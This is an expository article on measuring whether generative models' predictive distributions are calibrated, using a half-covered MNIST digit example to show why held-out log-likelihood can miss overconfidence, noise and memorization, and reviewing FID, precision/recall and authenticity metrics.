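# Measuring whether a generative model's predictive uncertainty is calibrated, and why held-out likelihood is not enough

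## Predictive distributions, completions and calibration

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new data of the kind it was trained on, such as images, text or simulated measurements. People often give it part of a data item, the *context*, and have it generate the rest, the *completion*. The context may be the visible pixels of a damaged photograph, a noisy telescope measurement or the opening of a text. Several completions usually fit the same context, so the model's full answer is a probability distribution over completions, from which a user can draw samples. That distribution is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual test of a model is held-out log-likelihood, the average log probability it assigns to real completions from outside its training data. This test uses only the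 probability of the completion that occurred, so it can miss serious faults in the other completions the model would produce.

Handwritten digits make a convenient case. If someone covers the left half of a 3, the visible strokes could also belong to an 8. Dupont and Suresha (2018), in *Probabilistic Semantic Inpainting with Pixel Constrained CNNs*, built a model that completes partly hidden images, among them black-and-white versions of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwriting. With c for the visible pixels and x for the whole image, the model computes

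p(x | c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, …, x₁, c)

where the product runs over the hidden pixels. It works through the image row by row. At each hidden pixel it computes the probabilities of black and white, given the visible pixels and the ones it has already filled in, then draws one of the two and moves on. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the finished completion. Where the visible pixels came from a 7, the model also produced many other digits that fitted them.

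Large language models use the same chain of conditional probabilities, with pieces of text in place of pixels. Other designs turn random noise into a sample, and getting a probability out of them can be much harder, as *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes. Generative adversarial networks, an early design of this type, give no exact density for their outputs. Diffusion models, which remove noise in many small steps, allow an exact calculation, but it is impractical. An evaluator of such a model often has only samples to work with.

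### The posterior predictive distribution

Limited data leave some questions about the world open. Bayesian statistics deals with this by averaging over the possible answers:

p(new | data) = ∫ p(new | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The left-hand side is the *posterior predictive distribution*, the probability of new data given the data observed so far. On the right, θ is a hypothesis about how the data arise, in practice often a setting of a model's parameters. The likelihood, p(new | θ), is the probability of the new data if that hypothesis is true. The posterior, p(θ | data), is the probability of the hypothesis given the observed data. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior, which is the probability of θ before seeing the data, by the probability of the data under θ, then rescaling so that the total over all hypotheses is one. The integral averages the predictions of all the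 hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

Suppose θ is the share of 3s among digits that share a particular visible half and, given the data, θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The predictive probability of a 3 is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The data in the formula can also be the model's context. In in-context learning, a user puts example data into the model's input, and the model predicts the next item without further training. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that such a model produces the formula's left-hand side directly. Training on many tasks fixes the balance between prior and likelihood implicitly, and nobody can adjust it by hand.

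The formula mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that would remain even if θ were known exactly. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing θ, and more data would reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates them by variance. If a 3 counts as 1 and an 8 as 0, the outcome in the example has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variances under the two hypotheses are 0.09 and 0.25, and their average, 0.17, is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.04 is the epistemic part, which is the variance between the two hypotheses' predictions. If θ were known to be exactly 0.7, the prediction would still be 70% but all 0.21 would be aleatoric, so a single probability for a single digit does not reveal the split.

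What counts as random also depends on the model. As Haußmann and colleagues note, a die roll is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion. Similarly, a digit model with information about the writer's habits might predict some of the variation that had looked random. Some physical processes, such as radioactive decay, have randomness that no richer model can remove, but handwriting is not one of them.

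### Calibration and sharpness

A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless, so Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, pair calibration with *sharpness*. Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is, and it depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

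Their simulated weather shows why both matter. Each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and forecasts the long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over many days, a 90% interval from either forecaster contains the outcome 90% of the time, but the ideal interval extends about 1.64 to each side of its centre and the climatological one about 2.33.

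On days when μ is 0, the climatological 90% interval contains the outcome 98% of the time, but when μ is 2, it does so only about 63% of the time. The forecaster has *marginal calibration*, agreement between probabilities and frequencies on average over all contexts, but lacks *conditional calibration*, the same agreement within each context. The same distinction applies to *coverage*, the rate at which the truth falls inside a region to which the model gave a stated probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that intervals can cover too little in one part of a population and too much in another while average coverage is correct.

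Terms vary between fields, and "marginal calibration" is especially easy to misread. Gneiting and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean that the average of the forecast distributions equals the long-run distribution of outcomes. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, keep that meaning and rank *auto-calibration* above it. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, across all the occasions on which it issues a given distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. They call this the strongest notion of calibration definable from forecasts and outcomes alone. The climatological forecaster still satisfies it, because it always issues the same distribution and outcomes follow that distribution in the long run. Detecting that this forecaster ignores context requires a check that also uses the context.

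Evaluators who estimate a model's probabilities from a handful of samples can find miscalibration that the model does not have. Resin and colleagues consider a forecaster who draws a few samples from the exactly correct distribution and states their proportions as the forecast. That forecast is right on average but not auto-calibrated. With one draw from a 70/30 distribution over 3 and 8, for example, the forecast is always "certainly a 3" or "certainly an 8", and each is often wrong.

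### One true completion per context

Conditional calibration is the real goal. If a model had correct coverage for every region of possible completions in every context, its distribution would be the true one. But Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* that nobody can check this directly, because a dataset typically holds only one true signal per measurement. Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIRA* that the share of the model's samples that land in a region estimates the model's probability for that region, but a single true outcome, which is either in the region or outside it, cannot estimate the true probability. Every method for measuring calibration has to deal in some way with having only one true outcome per context.

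More data of the same kind does not help much. Half of a 28-by-28 image has 392 pixels, which can take 2³⁹² forms even in pure black and white, so an exact repeat of a visible half is rare. *Adversarial sampling of unknown and high-dimensional conditional distributions* (2021) observes that with continuous measurements, any particular value of the context has at most one data point. MNIST therefore looks unambiguous. *Conditional Generative Modeling via Learning the Latent Space* (2020) reports that each partial digit in the original dataset leads to only one output, so the paper overlays the top halves of some training images with those of others to create an ambiguous task.

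Another approach is to borrow correct answers from similar contexts. In *DiverseNet*, Firman, Campbell and colleagues (2020) show a model only the top-left quarter of each MNIST digit, find the eight training images whose top-left quarters match it most closely, and treat all eight full images as correct answers. This gives a usable test of whether a model finds the alternatives, but only a crude estimate of their frequencies. Eight answers can express probabilities only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and because the eight contexts are only similar to the original, the result depends on how similarity is defined.

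With unlimited data, a strictly proper scoring rule can identify the correct model from many contexts, even if each has only one observed outcome. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated distribution and the outcome that occurred. It is *strictly proper* if its expected value is best only when the stated distribution is the true one. A theorem in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) extends this property to random pairs of context and outcome. The expected score over these pairs is best only for a model that states the true conditional distribution in essentially every context.

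The logarithmic score, −log p for an outcome given probability p, is strictly proper. The *entropy* of a distribution is its average logarithmic score on outcomes drawn from that same distribution. It measures how spread out the distribution is, in nats when the logarithm is natural. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from a true distribution q to a model p is the average of log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q, and is zero only when the two are equal. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses entropy to split uncertainty in another way. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy under the separate hypotheses, and the epistemic part is the difference. For the digit with θ at 0.9 or 0.5, these are about 0.61, 0.51 and 0.10 nats.

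The theorem guarantees less for real models, which are all imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel acknowledge that different proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently, even with infinite data. Training on a proper score also does not ensure calibration. Remy and colleagues list the reasons: training uses finite batches of data, it can stop at a local optimum, and the model may be *misspecified*, meaning that its family of distributions does not contain the true one.

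Guarantees within each context are also impossible without assumptions about the data distribution. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to turn any model's outputs into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, but it guarantees that probability only on average across inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) cites two proofs from 2012 that no finite amount of held-out data can guarantee it for each input if the distribution is unrestricted. This does not contradict the theorem about proper scores, because that theorem concerns expected values, which an evaluator can only estimate.

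### Four models of a half-covered digit

Suppose that digits with one particular visible half turn out to be a 3 in 70% of cases and an 8 in 30%. No real evaluator would know these figures, but granting them makes it possible to say in advance what a good measure ought to find. Four models complete the digit with these probabilities:

| | 3 | 8 | Other digits | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
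| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Model C | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 99% |
| Model D | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |

Many different pixel patterns draw a 3, so the example also assumes that whenever a model draws a digit, the handwriting is realistic.

Model A is correct, so a good measure should not penalize it for being uncertain, or for returning an 8 when the hidden digit was a 3. Measures of distance from the true image do penalize it. Dupont and Suresha compared their model with Neural Processes, another method for completing images, on 100 photographs of faces. The Neural Process completions tended to be blurry, and a blurry image is never very far from any of the possible answers because it lies between them. Their average absolute pixel error was 19.9%, almost the same as the 19.8% for the sharper, more varied completions from Dupont and Suresha's model.

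Model B never returns a bad image, and its most probable digit is the same as A's. But B is overconfident. It gives 99% probability to something that happens 70% of the time, so a user who draws a hundred samples will see about one 8. A good measure should show that B's samples are valid but have too little variety and the wrong frequencies. Overconfidence is the fault to expect in practice. Remy and colleagues cite findings that normalizing flows, a type of generative model with exact densities, are frequently overconfident, and that diffusion models understate uncertainty despite producing very good samples.

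Model C returns noise 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like A. A good measure should show that almost everything a user receives is worthless and, separately, that 3s and 8s still appear in the right ratio among the remaining samples. The separate result determines the remedy, because a filter that discards noise would turn C into A but would do nothing for B, whose samples all look fine.

Model D does not use the visible half of the image and returns the ten digits equally often. All ten are equally common in the data, so its output over many images has exactly the right mix. D is the equivalent of a climatological forecast, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness. Under a good measure, D should count as marginally calibrated but still fail, because 80% of its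 completions for this digit do not fit the visible strokes.

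## What held-out log-likelihood measures and what it misses

Log loss is held-out log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so lower is better. When the hidden digit is a 3, Model A's loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats and the overconfident Model B's is only 0.010. B therefore has a lower loss than A, the correct model, on the 70% of test items that are 3s. B's average loss is still higher because its loss on each 8 is 4.605 nats, compared with 1.204 for A.

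| | Loss on a 3 | Loss on an 8 | Average loss | Excess over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| Model C | 4.962 | 5.809 | 5.216 | 4.605 |
| Model D | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 1.692 |

These figures cover only the identity of the digit. Log loss works well here, ranking the correct model first and Model C, which returns noise 99% of the time, last. It works less well when the score covers all the pixels.

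### Entropy plus divergence

Write q for the true distribution of completions in some context and p for the model's. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

−∑ q(x) log p(x) = −∑ q(x) log q(x) + ∑ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The middle step subtracts and adds back the same quantity, ∑ q log q. H(q) is the entropy of the data, which no model can change, and KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. Over many contexts, both terms become averages. In the table, the entropy is 0.611 nats and the last column is the divergence. Model C gives both the 3 and the 8 a hundredth of their true probability, so its divergence is ln 100, or 4.605 nats.

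Each term in the divergence is weighted by q(x), so a completion that never occurs contributes nothing directly. Any probability a model puts on such a completion affects the loss only by leaving less for the completions that do occur. If C put its 99% on neatly drawn 5s instead of noise, its loss would be the same.

The evaluator sees only the sum of the two parts. A loss of about 1.39 nats could come from Model B, or from a model that returns noise 54% of the time and otherwise draws 3s and 8s at the right rates. It could also come from a perfect model of a more ambiguous visible half, one that fits four digits equally often, since ln 4 = 1.386. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, object that likelihood merges distinct failures into one uninterpretable score, and they measure the quality and variety of samples separately.

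More test data cannot separate the entropy from the divergence. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the divergence depends on the unknown density of the data, so in general nobody can estimate it. For discrete data, the log loss is an upper bound on the divergence because entropy cannot be negative, but this bound is of little use if the entropy of an image is hundreds of nats. An evaluator can still compare two models on the same items. The entropy cancels, so the difference in loss estimates the difference in divergence. This shows which model is closer to the true distribution, as measured by divergence, but not how far away either of them is.

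Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many models describe them with a continuous density. Such a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images, by placing ever narrower spikes on the 256 permitted values. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe the usual remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. They show that a model's average log density on the noisy data then cannot exceed the log-likelihood of a corresponding discrete model on the original images. The log density still depends on the units of the pixel values. Dividing them all by 256 raises it by 5.5 nats per value, or about 17,000 nats for a 32 by 32 colour photograph, which has 3,072 values. Log densities are therefore informative only for comparing models scored on the same scale.

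### Noise at a price of 4.61 nats

The best-known argument against using likelihood to judge samples comes from van den Oord (2015), whose own models scored well on it. In *Deep architectures for feature extraction and generative modeling*, he trained layered mixtures of Gaussian distributions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. His best model reached a test log-likelihood of at least 6,384 nats per image, compared with 4,893 for a single Gaussian and 5,372 for NICE, an early normalizing flow. Yet his models' samples looked cloudy, lacked strong edges, and did not resemble real photographs.

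To explain this he used an argument that he had also published with Joni Dambre. Take the best possible model p and mix it with a model n that produces noise:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 n(x)

Ninety-nine samples in a hundred from m are noise. But m(x) is never smaller than 0.01 p(x), so for every image

−log m(x) ≤ −log p(x) + log 100

The mixture loses at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats per image, and slightly less if the noise model gives real images some probability.

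This limit does not depend on the size of the image, whereas the log-likelihood grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. Theis and colleagues note that models of CIFAR-10 images can differ by thousands of nats. The gap between the single Gaussian and NICE is smaller, at 479 nats. Even so, someone could dilute NICE with noise until only one sample in 10²⁰⁸ came from NICE, and the mixture would still score about as well as the Gaussian.

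The same is true of text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, describe a language model that outputs the single word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise produces an ordinary document. Its loss is at most log 100 (6.64 bits or 4.61 nats) per document higher than that of a model that always produces ordinary documents. Evaluators usually report a language model's loss per *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, or as *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the extra loss is less than 0.005 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.05. The "yay" model is far less useful than the ordinary one, but it also makes far fewer false statements, because "yay" asserts nothing. Both differences barely affect the loss.

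For the half-covered digit, the chain rule of probability shows how a bad model overtakes a good one. If every clean image shows one recognizable digit, then

loss on the image = loss on the digit + loss on the pixels, given the digit

Suppose C predicts the pixels 10 nats better than A given the digit, perhaps because it has a finer model of stroke thickness. That is 0.026 nats per pixel over the 392 hidden pixels, which is probably too small to notice in the samples. C is 4.605 nats worse on the digit, so it beats A by about 5.4 nats overall while returning noise 99% of the time. With the same advantage on the pixels, B beats A by about 9.2 nats, yet a user who needs to know how often the digit is an 8 would get 1% instead of 30%.

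This can happen only if A's distribution over whole images is not exactly right. If it were, no other model could predict the pixels better. A is right only about the digit, and the score combines the digit with hundreds of pixels, most of which have little to do with the question.

### Convincing samples with a poor score

The opposite failure, good samples with poor likelihood, is easier to build. A lookup table that stores the training images and returns one at random produces perfect-looking samples, but it assigns zero probability to any new image, so its loss on test data is infinite. Theis and colleagues put a narrow Gaussian around each stored image, with noise too faint to see, which makes the loss finite but still very high. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a test image differs from the nearest stored image by 0.1 at a typical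 pixel. That pixel is ten standard deviations from the Gaussian's mean, which adds 50 nats to the loss, while the Gaussian's high peak density subtracts less than 4.

Lookup tables can also score well when a model generates samples but provides no density, so that its likelihood has to be estimated. For years researchers did this with *Parzen window* estimates, which put a Gaussian around each sample and compute the likelihood of the test data under the resulting density. Theis and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 10,000 samples made by running k-means, a simple clustering method, on the training images. These scored 313 nats, while real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243 and a generative adversarial network scored 225. The clustering model's actual log-likelihood is minus infinity. A proper score would not rank a lookup table above the true distribution,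 so the problem is the Parzen estimate rather than likelihood itself.

Theis and colleagues then combine the lookup table with the mixture argument. They mix an existing model with near-copies of training images instead of noise, giving the near-copies 99% of the weight. Samples from the mixture look real 99% of the time, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Any model can therefore be changed to produce excellent or terrible samples while barely lowering its likelihood, which is why they call the two properties largely independent. This argument shows only that likelihood and sample quality can diverge. They also cite an earlier study in which the likelihood of several models correlated with how well their samples fooled people. Those models were all trained on likelihood and worked on small image patches, and Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may disappear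 with other kinds of training.

### When the context rescues the completions

The mixture argument, as van den Oord wrote it, does not show that a high-likelihood model can complete images badly, though people often cite it as if it did. Theis and colleagues say so themselves, in a passage that gets less attention than the argument it qualifies.

Split each image into a visible part c and a hidden part h. A mixture over whole images has the joint distribution

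m(c, h) = 0.01 p(c) p(h | c) + 0.99 n(c) n(h | c)

Dividing by m(c) gives the distribution of completions:

m(h | c) = α p(h | c) + (1 − α) n(h | c), where α = 0.01 p(c) / [0.01 p(c) + 0.99 n(c)]

The weight α is the posterior probability that the visible part came from the good component, and its prior value is 1%. Suppose the visible part c is half of a black-and-white digit. Pure noise gives every pattern of 392 pixels the same probability, 2⁻³⁹², which is a loss of 272 nats. If the good component's loss on this half is, say, 50 nats, the odds in its favour are e^(272 − 50 − 4.6), or about 10⁹⁴ to 1. The model therefore completes the digit almost exactly as well as p alone, even though 99 in 100 of its unconditional samples are noise.

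The loss divides in the same way, with almost all of the 4.61 nats falling on the visible half and almost none on the hidden half given the visible one. Kalai and Vempala's model also has this property. Its loss from "yay" occurs at the first token of a document, and if a prompt begins any other way, the model continues it like an ordinary language model.

Conditioning on the context helps only if the bad component assigns that context low probability. If the bad component models the visible halves well and goes wrong only in the hidden ones, n(c) is close to p(c), α stays near 1%, and almost every completion is bad. A very short context may also contain too little information to rule out the bad component.

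Model C has its mixing inside the conditional distribution:

m(h | c) = 0.01 p(h | c) + 0.99 n(h | c)

Here the weights are fixed at 1% and 99% for every context, so the visible half can't change them. This is the version of the argument that applies to completions. An evaluator can penalize the mixture only by scoring the hidden part given the visible part, and even then the penalty is only 4.61 nats per completion.

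A model that writes one token at a time can come to resemble Model C through small errors. Suppose that at each token it has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake that spoils the rest of the text, that real text never contains such mistakes, and that the model is otherwise perfect. The extra loss is −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 5 nats, yet 99.3% of generated texts of that length contain at least one mistake. The model continues from its own text during generation, but always from the true text during scoring. Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019), in *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, mention this accumulation of errors as a practical reason why models that generate step by step can produce worse samples than their likelihood suggests.

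The same mechanism can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) traces the narrow range of language models' outputs to local properties of their conditional distributions, and suggests that effective remedies may have to improve conditional calibration directly. Its theory relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the same share of next steps is valid after every opening. The paper presents the theory as an explanation of how the problem can arise, not as a full account of real models.

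Held-out likelihood can also miss errors from approximate sampling, because the samples may then come from a different distribution than the one the evaluator scores. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), which trains diffusion models on text, gives this as its reason for also reporting the samples' perplexity under a separate language model, GPT-2 Large, and the entropy of the words within each sample. The entropy falls when a text repeats itself.

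### Accuracy, confidence and long averages

Log loss can also prefer the less accurate of two models. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence. If it is right in a share a of cases and gives its chosen answer probability 1 − γ, its loss is

−a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

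A model with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence has a log loss of 0.611 nats, the same as Model A. A model with 75% accuracy and 99% confidence has a log loss of 1.159 nats. It would need about 87% accuracy at that confidence to match the first model's loss.

Veličković and colleagues treat this as a defect in a tool for choosing models. It is one for someone who only wants the model that is right most often, but someone who will act on the stated probabilities should want the score to behave this way, because a model that is wrong a quarter of the time should not assign 99% probability to its answers. Their experiment shows when these two aims favor different models. They trained a small model to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saved it every 100 training steps, and tested each saved version. On strings of the length used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy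 had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss nearly always went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation became positive. The most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities because it was also among the most confident.

They also prove a result about averaging, using models that have to copy a string of bits. For a broad class of the transformer networks behind most language models, confident success on one sufficiently long string implies failure on another that differs in a single bit, because the model copies the original bit instead. The loss on that bit is large, but as with the "yay" model, a fixed loss is divided by a growing number of tokens, so the average loss approaches that of the correctly copied string. They observed the same trend, with noisier results, in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, using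 a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. An evaluator who looked at the loss token by token would find the error.

### The case for likelihood

Log loss is still a strictly proper score, and it rewards sharpness as well as calibration. Model D is marginally calibrated, but it incurs 1.692 nats of loss because it does not use the visible strokes. Kalai and Vempala similarly observe that, if computation is ignored, a language model can get close to calibration in their sense by producing statements uniformly at random, but no one can expect to bring the divergence close to zero.

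Likelihood penalizes a model especially heavily for giving little or no probability to things that occur in the data. If Model B's probability for an 8 fell from 1% to 0.01%, its average loss would rise from 1.389 to 2.763 nats, and at zero the loss would be infinite. Razavi and colleagues give this as a reason for training on likelihood. A model trained this way must assign some probability to every training example to avoid an infinite loss, whereas generative adversarial networks can omit whole kinds of image and still produce excellent samples.

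The same severity has a drawback when the model family does not contain the true distribution. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data that formed several clusters. Maximizing likelihood produced a wide Gaussian that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them. Minimizing either of two other measures of distance produced a narrow one that fitted one cluster well and ignored the rest. Samples from the narrow Gaussian would look better, but someone compressing data would want the wide one, because it never assigns an extremely small probability to a real item. Van den Oord notes that likelihood penalizes over-generalizing much less than overfitting.

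The second argument for likelihood is that it exposes memorization. Razavi and colleagues stress that a model that only stores its training data can get a perfect result on several popular sample-based measures, whereas its held-out loss is infinite. Their own system compresses images into short codes and then models the codes in two stages. The losses were 3.40 on training data and 3.41 on validation data for one stage, and 3.45 on both for the other, which they take as evidence that neither stage had overfitted. That inference is sound, but held-out loss can miss memorization in a model that also generalizes. If a model returns stored training images 99% of the time and samples from a good model the other 1%, its held-out loss is at most 4.61 nats per image higher than the good model's. A good held-out score therefore shows that a model has learned something general, but most of its samples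 may still be memorized.

Razavi and colleagues also say that pixel likelihood is not always a good measure of sample quality, and that it gives a model no particular incentive to get the overall structure of an image right. Their model uses codes more than 30 times smaller than the images, so that it need not spend capacity on negligible detail. Similarly, in the digit example, log loss ranked the four models sensibly when it scored only the digit. But changing what is scored limits comparison, so the losses Razavi and colleagues report can be compared only with those of models that use the same codes.

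Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to averaging. The divergence is the mean of log(q/p) over real outcomes, and very different patterns can have the same mean. They propose looking at the share of outcomes for which the true probability is at least N times the model's, which they call the *coverage profile*. This is a different use of "coverage" from the coverage of intervals. For Model B that share is 30% at any N up to 30, because only the 8s get too little probability. For Model C it is 100% at any N up to 100. In their analysis, N is the number of completions a user draws before picking the best one.

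Chen and colleagues prove that training on likelihood tends to produce a good coverage profile, and that the profile can improve faster than the loss does. This strongly supports likelihood as a training objective, but it is less helpful for evaluation. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse, and for large N the profile better predicted whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. The coverage profile also depends on the unknown true probabilities, so outside of artificial tasks an evaluator has to use substitutes for it.

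Propriety means that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but a model with a good score may still be far from the truth. Pinsker's inequality guarantees closeness only when the KL divergence is very small. It states that an event's probability under the model can differ from its true probability by at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats for a whole completion would therefore put every probability within 10 percentage points of the truth. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so the inequality rules nothing out. Model C has a divergence of 4.605 nats, and its probability of noise is off by 99 points.

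To show from likelihood alone that a model is calibrated, an evaluator would have to know the entropy of the data to within a small fraction of a nat and measure the model's average loss just as precisely. If the loss had a standard deviation of 300 nats across images, the average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would still be uncertain by about 3 nats. Comparing a language model's loss with the entropy of its own output avoids the need for the true entropy, but that is a different test. For photographs, likelihood can still only be used to compare models. Van den Oord's best model improved on NICE by about 1,000 nats per image, but an evaluator could not tell from the scores how much more improvement was possible.

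## Measuring the quality and diversity of samples directly

An evaluator can compare a set of generated items with a set of real ones without using the model's probabilities. This works even for models that give no density, such as generative adversarial networks. Most methods also need a way to judge how similar two items are. For images, this usually relies on a *feature extractor*, a neural network trained for another task that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content.

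### Fréchet distance

The most widely used measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The evaluator passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g). FID is the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

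FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower values are better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

Two distributions can have a Fréchet distance of zero and still look nothing alike. Suppose that half of the real images have a feature value of −1 and half have +1. A model whose values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 has a distance of zero because its mean and variance match, although its values are most often near 0, where there are no real images. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites a finding that Inception features of standard datasets also fail tests of normality.

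The features FID uses also cause problems. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that training for recognition teaches a network to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. Yet FID can also react strongly to slight changes. When Razavi and colleagues compressed and reconstructed real photographs, the FID was about 10 instead of about 2. Changing the resizing method can shift FID by several points on identical data. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that in extreme cases, further degrading the images improves the score.

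*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) points out that the best image generators now have better FID scores than real validation images, but remain well behind them when the comparison uses six feature extractors instead of one. *AdvFD* (2026) reviews work that trains generators to reduce a Fréchet distance directly. After such training, a low distance on the same features is weak evidence that the samples are better in any other respect.

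FID also combines bad samples and missing variety in one number, a criticism that *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) also makes. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* splits FID exactly into contributions from different directions in feature space. This helps locate a discrepancy but still assumes that the features are Gaussian.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure quality and diversity separately. The *support* of a distribution is the region where it can produce data. Precision is the share of generated samples that lie in the support of the real data, and recall is the share of real data that lies in the support of the model. To estimate a support, the evaluator draws a ball around each sample in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and uses the union of the balls. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative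 Models* (2025) describes a fuller version, a curve showing how much of each distribution one can recover from parts of their common support.

If we know the exact supports for the half-covered digit, Model C has a precision of 1% and Model D 20%, as they should. But all four models have a recall of 100%, including the overconfident Model B, because B can draw an 8 even though it rarely does. Precision and recall depend on which outputs are possible, not how often they occur.

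Alaa and colleagues showed this on MNIST. They generated 1,000 images of each digit, then replaced randomly chosen images of the digits 1 to 9 with new zeros. With 90% of those images replaced, about 9,100 of the 10,000 images are zeros. Ordinary precision and recall did not change until the other digits were all gone. Outliers also distort these metrics. An isolated real image is far from its neighbours, so its ball covers a lot of empty space, and any bad sample that lands there counts as realistic.

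### Typical samples and copied samples

Alaa and colleagues proposed a three-part measure to fix these problems. *α-precision* is the share of generated samples inside the smallest region that holds a fraction α of the real data, and for a correct model it equals α for every α. *β-recall* swaps the roles of real and generated data. Suppose 3s and 8s occupy regions of equal size, with the data spread evenly within each. The smallest region holding 70% of the true completions is then the set of 3s, so α-precision at α = 0.7 is 70% for Model A and 99% for Model B.

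Alaa and colleagues prove that both curves are exactly right only if the two distributions are the same, so in principle this measure detects wrong frequencies. The practical estimate is weaker. A neural network maps the real data into a ball, and smaller balls with the same centre serve as the regions. Estimated α-precision therefore depends only on each sample's distance from the centre, and a model could replace 3s with 8s at the same distance without changing it. In the MNIST test, α-precision stayed level and β-recall fell as zeros made up more of the samples, which is what Alaa and colleagues wanted, since the images were still good.

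They also tested whether the measure could be used to pick useful data. Four models generated artificial records from a database of 99,557 COVID patients in Brazil. They trained a mortality predictor on each artificial dataset and tested it on real patients, using AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predictor trained on the dataset with the best ordinary precision had an AUC of 0.55, while the one trained on the dataset with the best α-precision, averaged over all levels, had an AUC of 0.79.

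The third part, *authenticity*, is meant to detect memorization, which FID, precision and recall do not. The evaluator finds the training item closest to each generated sample, and counts the sample as a copy if it is closer to that item than any other training item is. In a 2020 competition to generate intensive-care records, the winning entry only added noise to real records. It did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic of the 16 entries.

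However, authenticity scores need a baseline, because the test often flags new samples by chance. It flags a sample when the sample and a training item are each other's nearest neighbours. With a large training set and a smooth distribution, this happens to two-thirds of fresh samples in one dimension and about half in many dimensions, so a perfect model would score between about 0.33 and 0.5. A model that copied nobody could score 0.4, which Alaa and colleagues interpret as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed. Scoring held-out real records would provide the right baseline.

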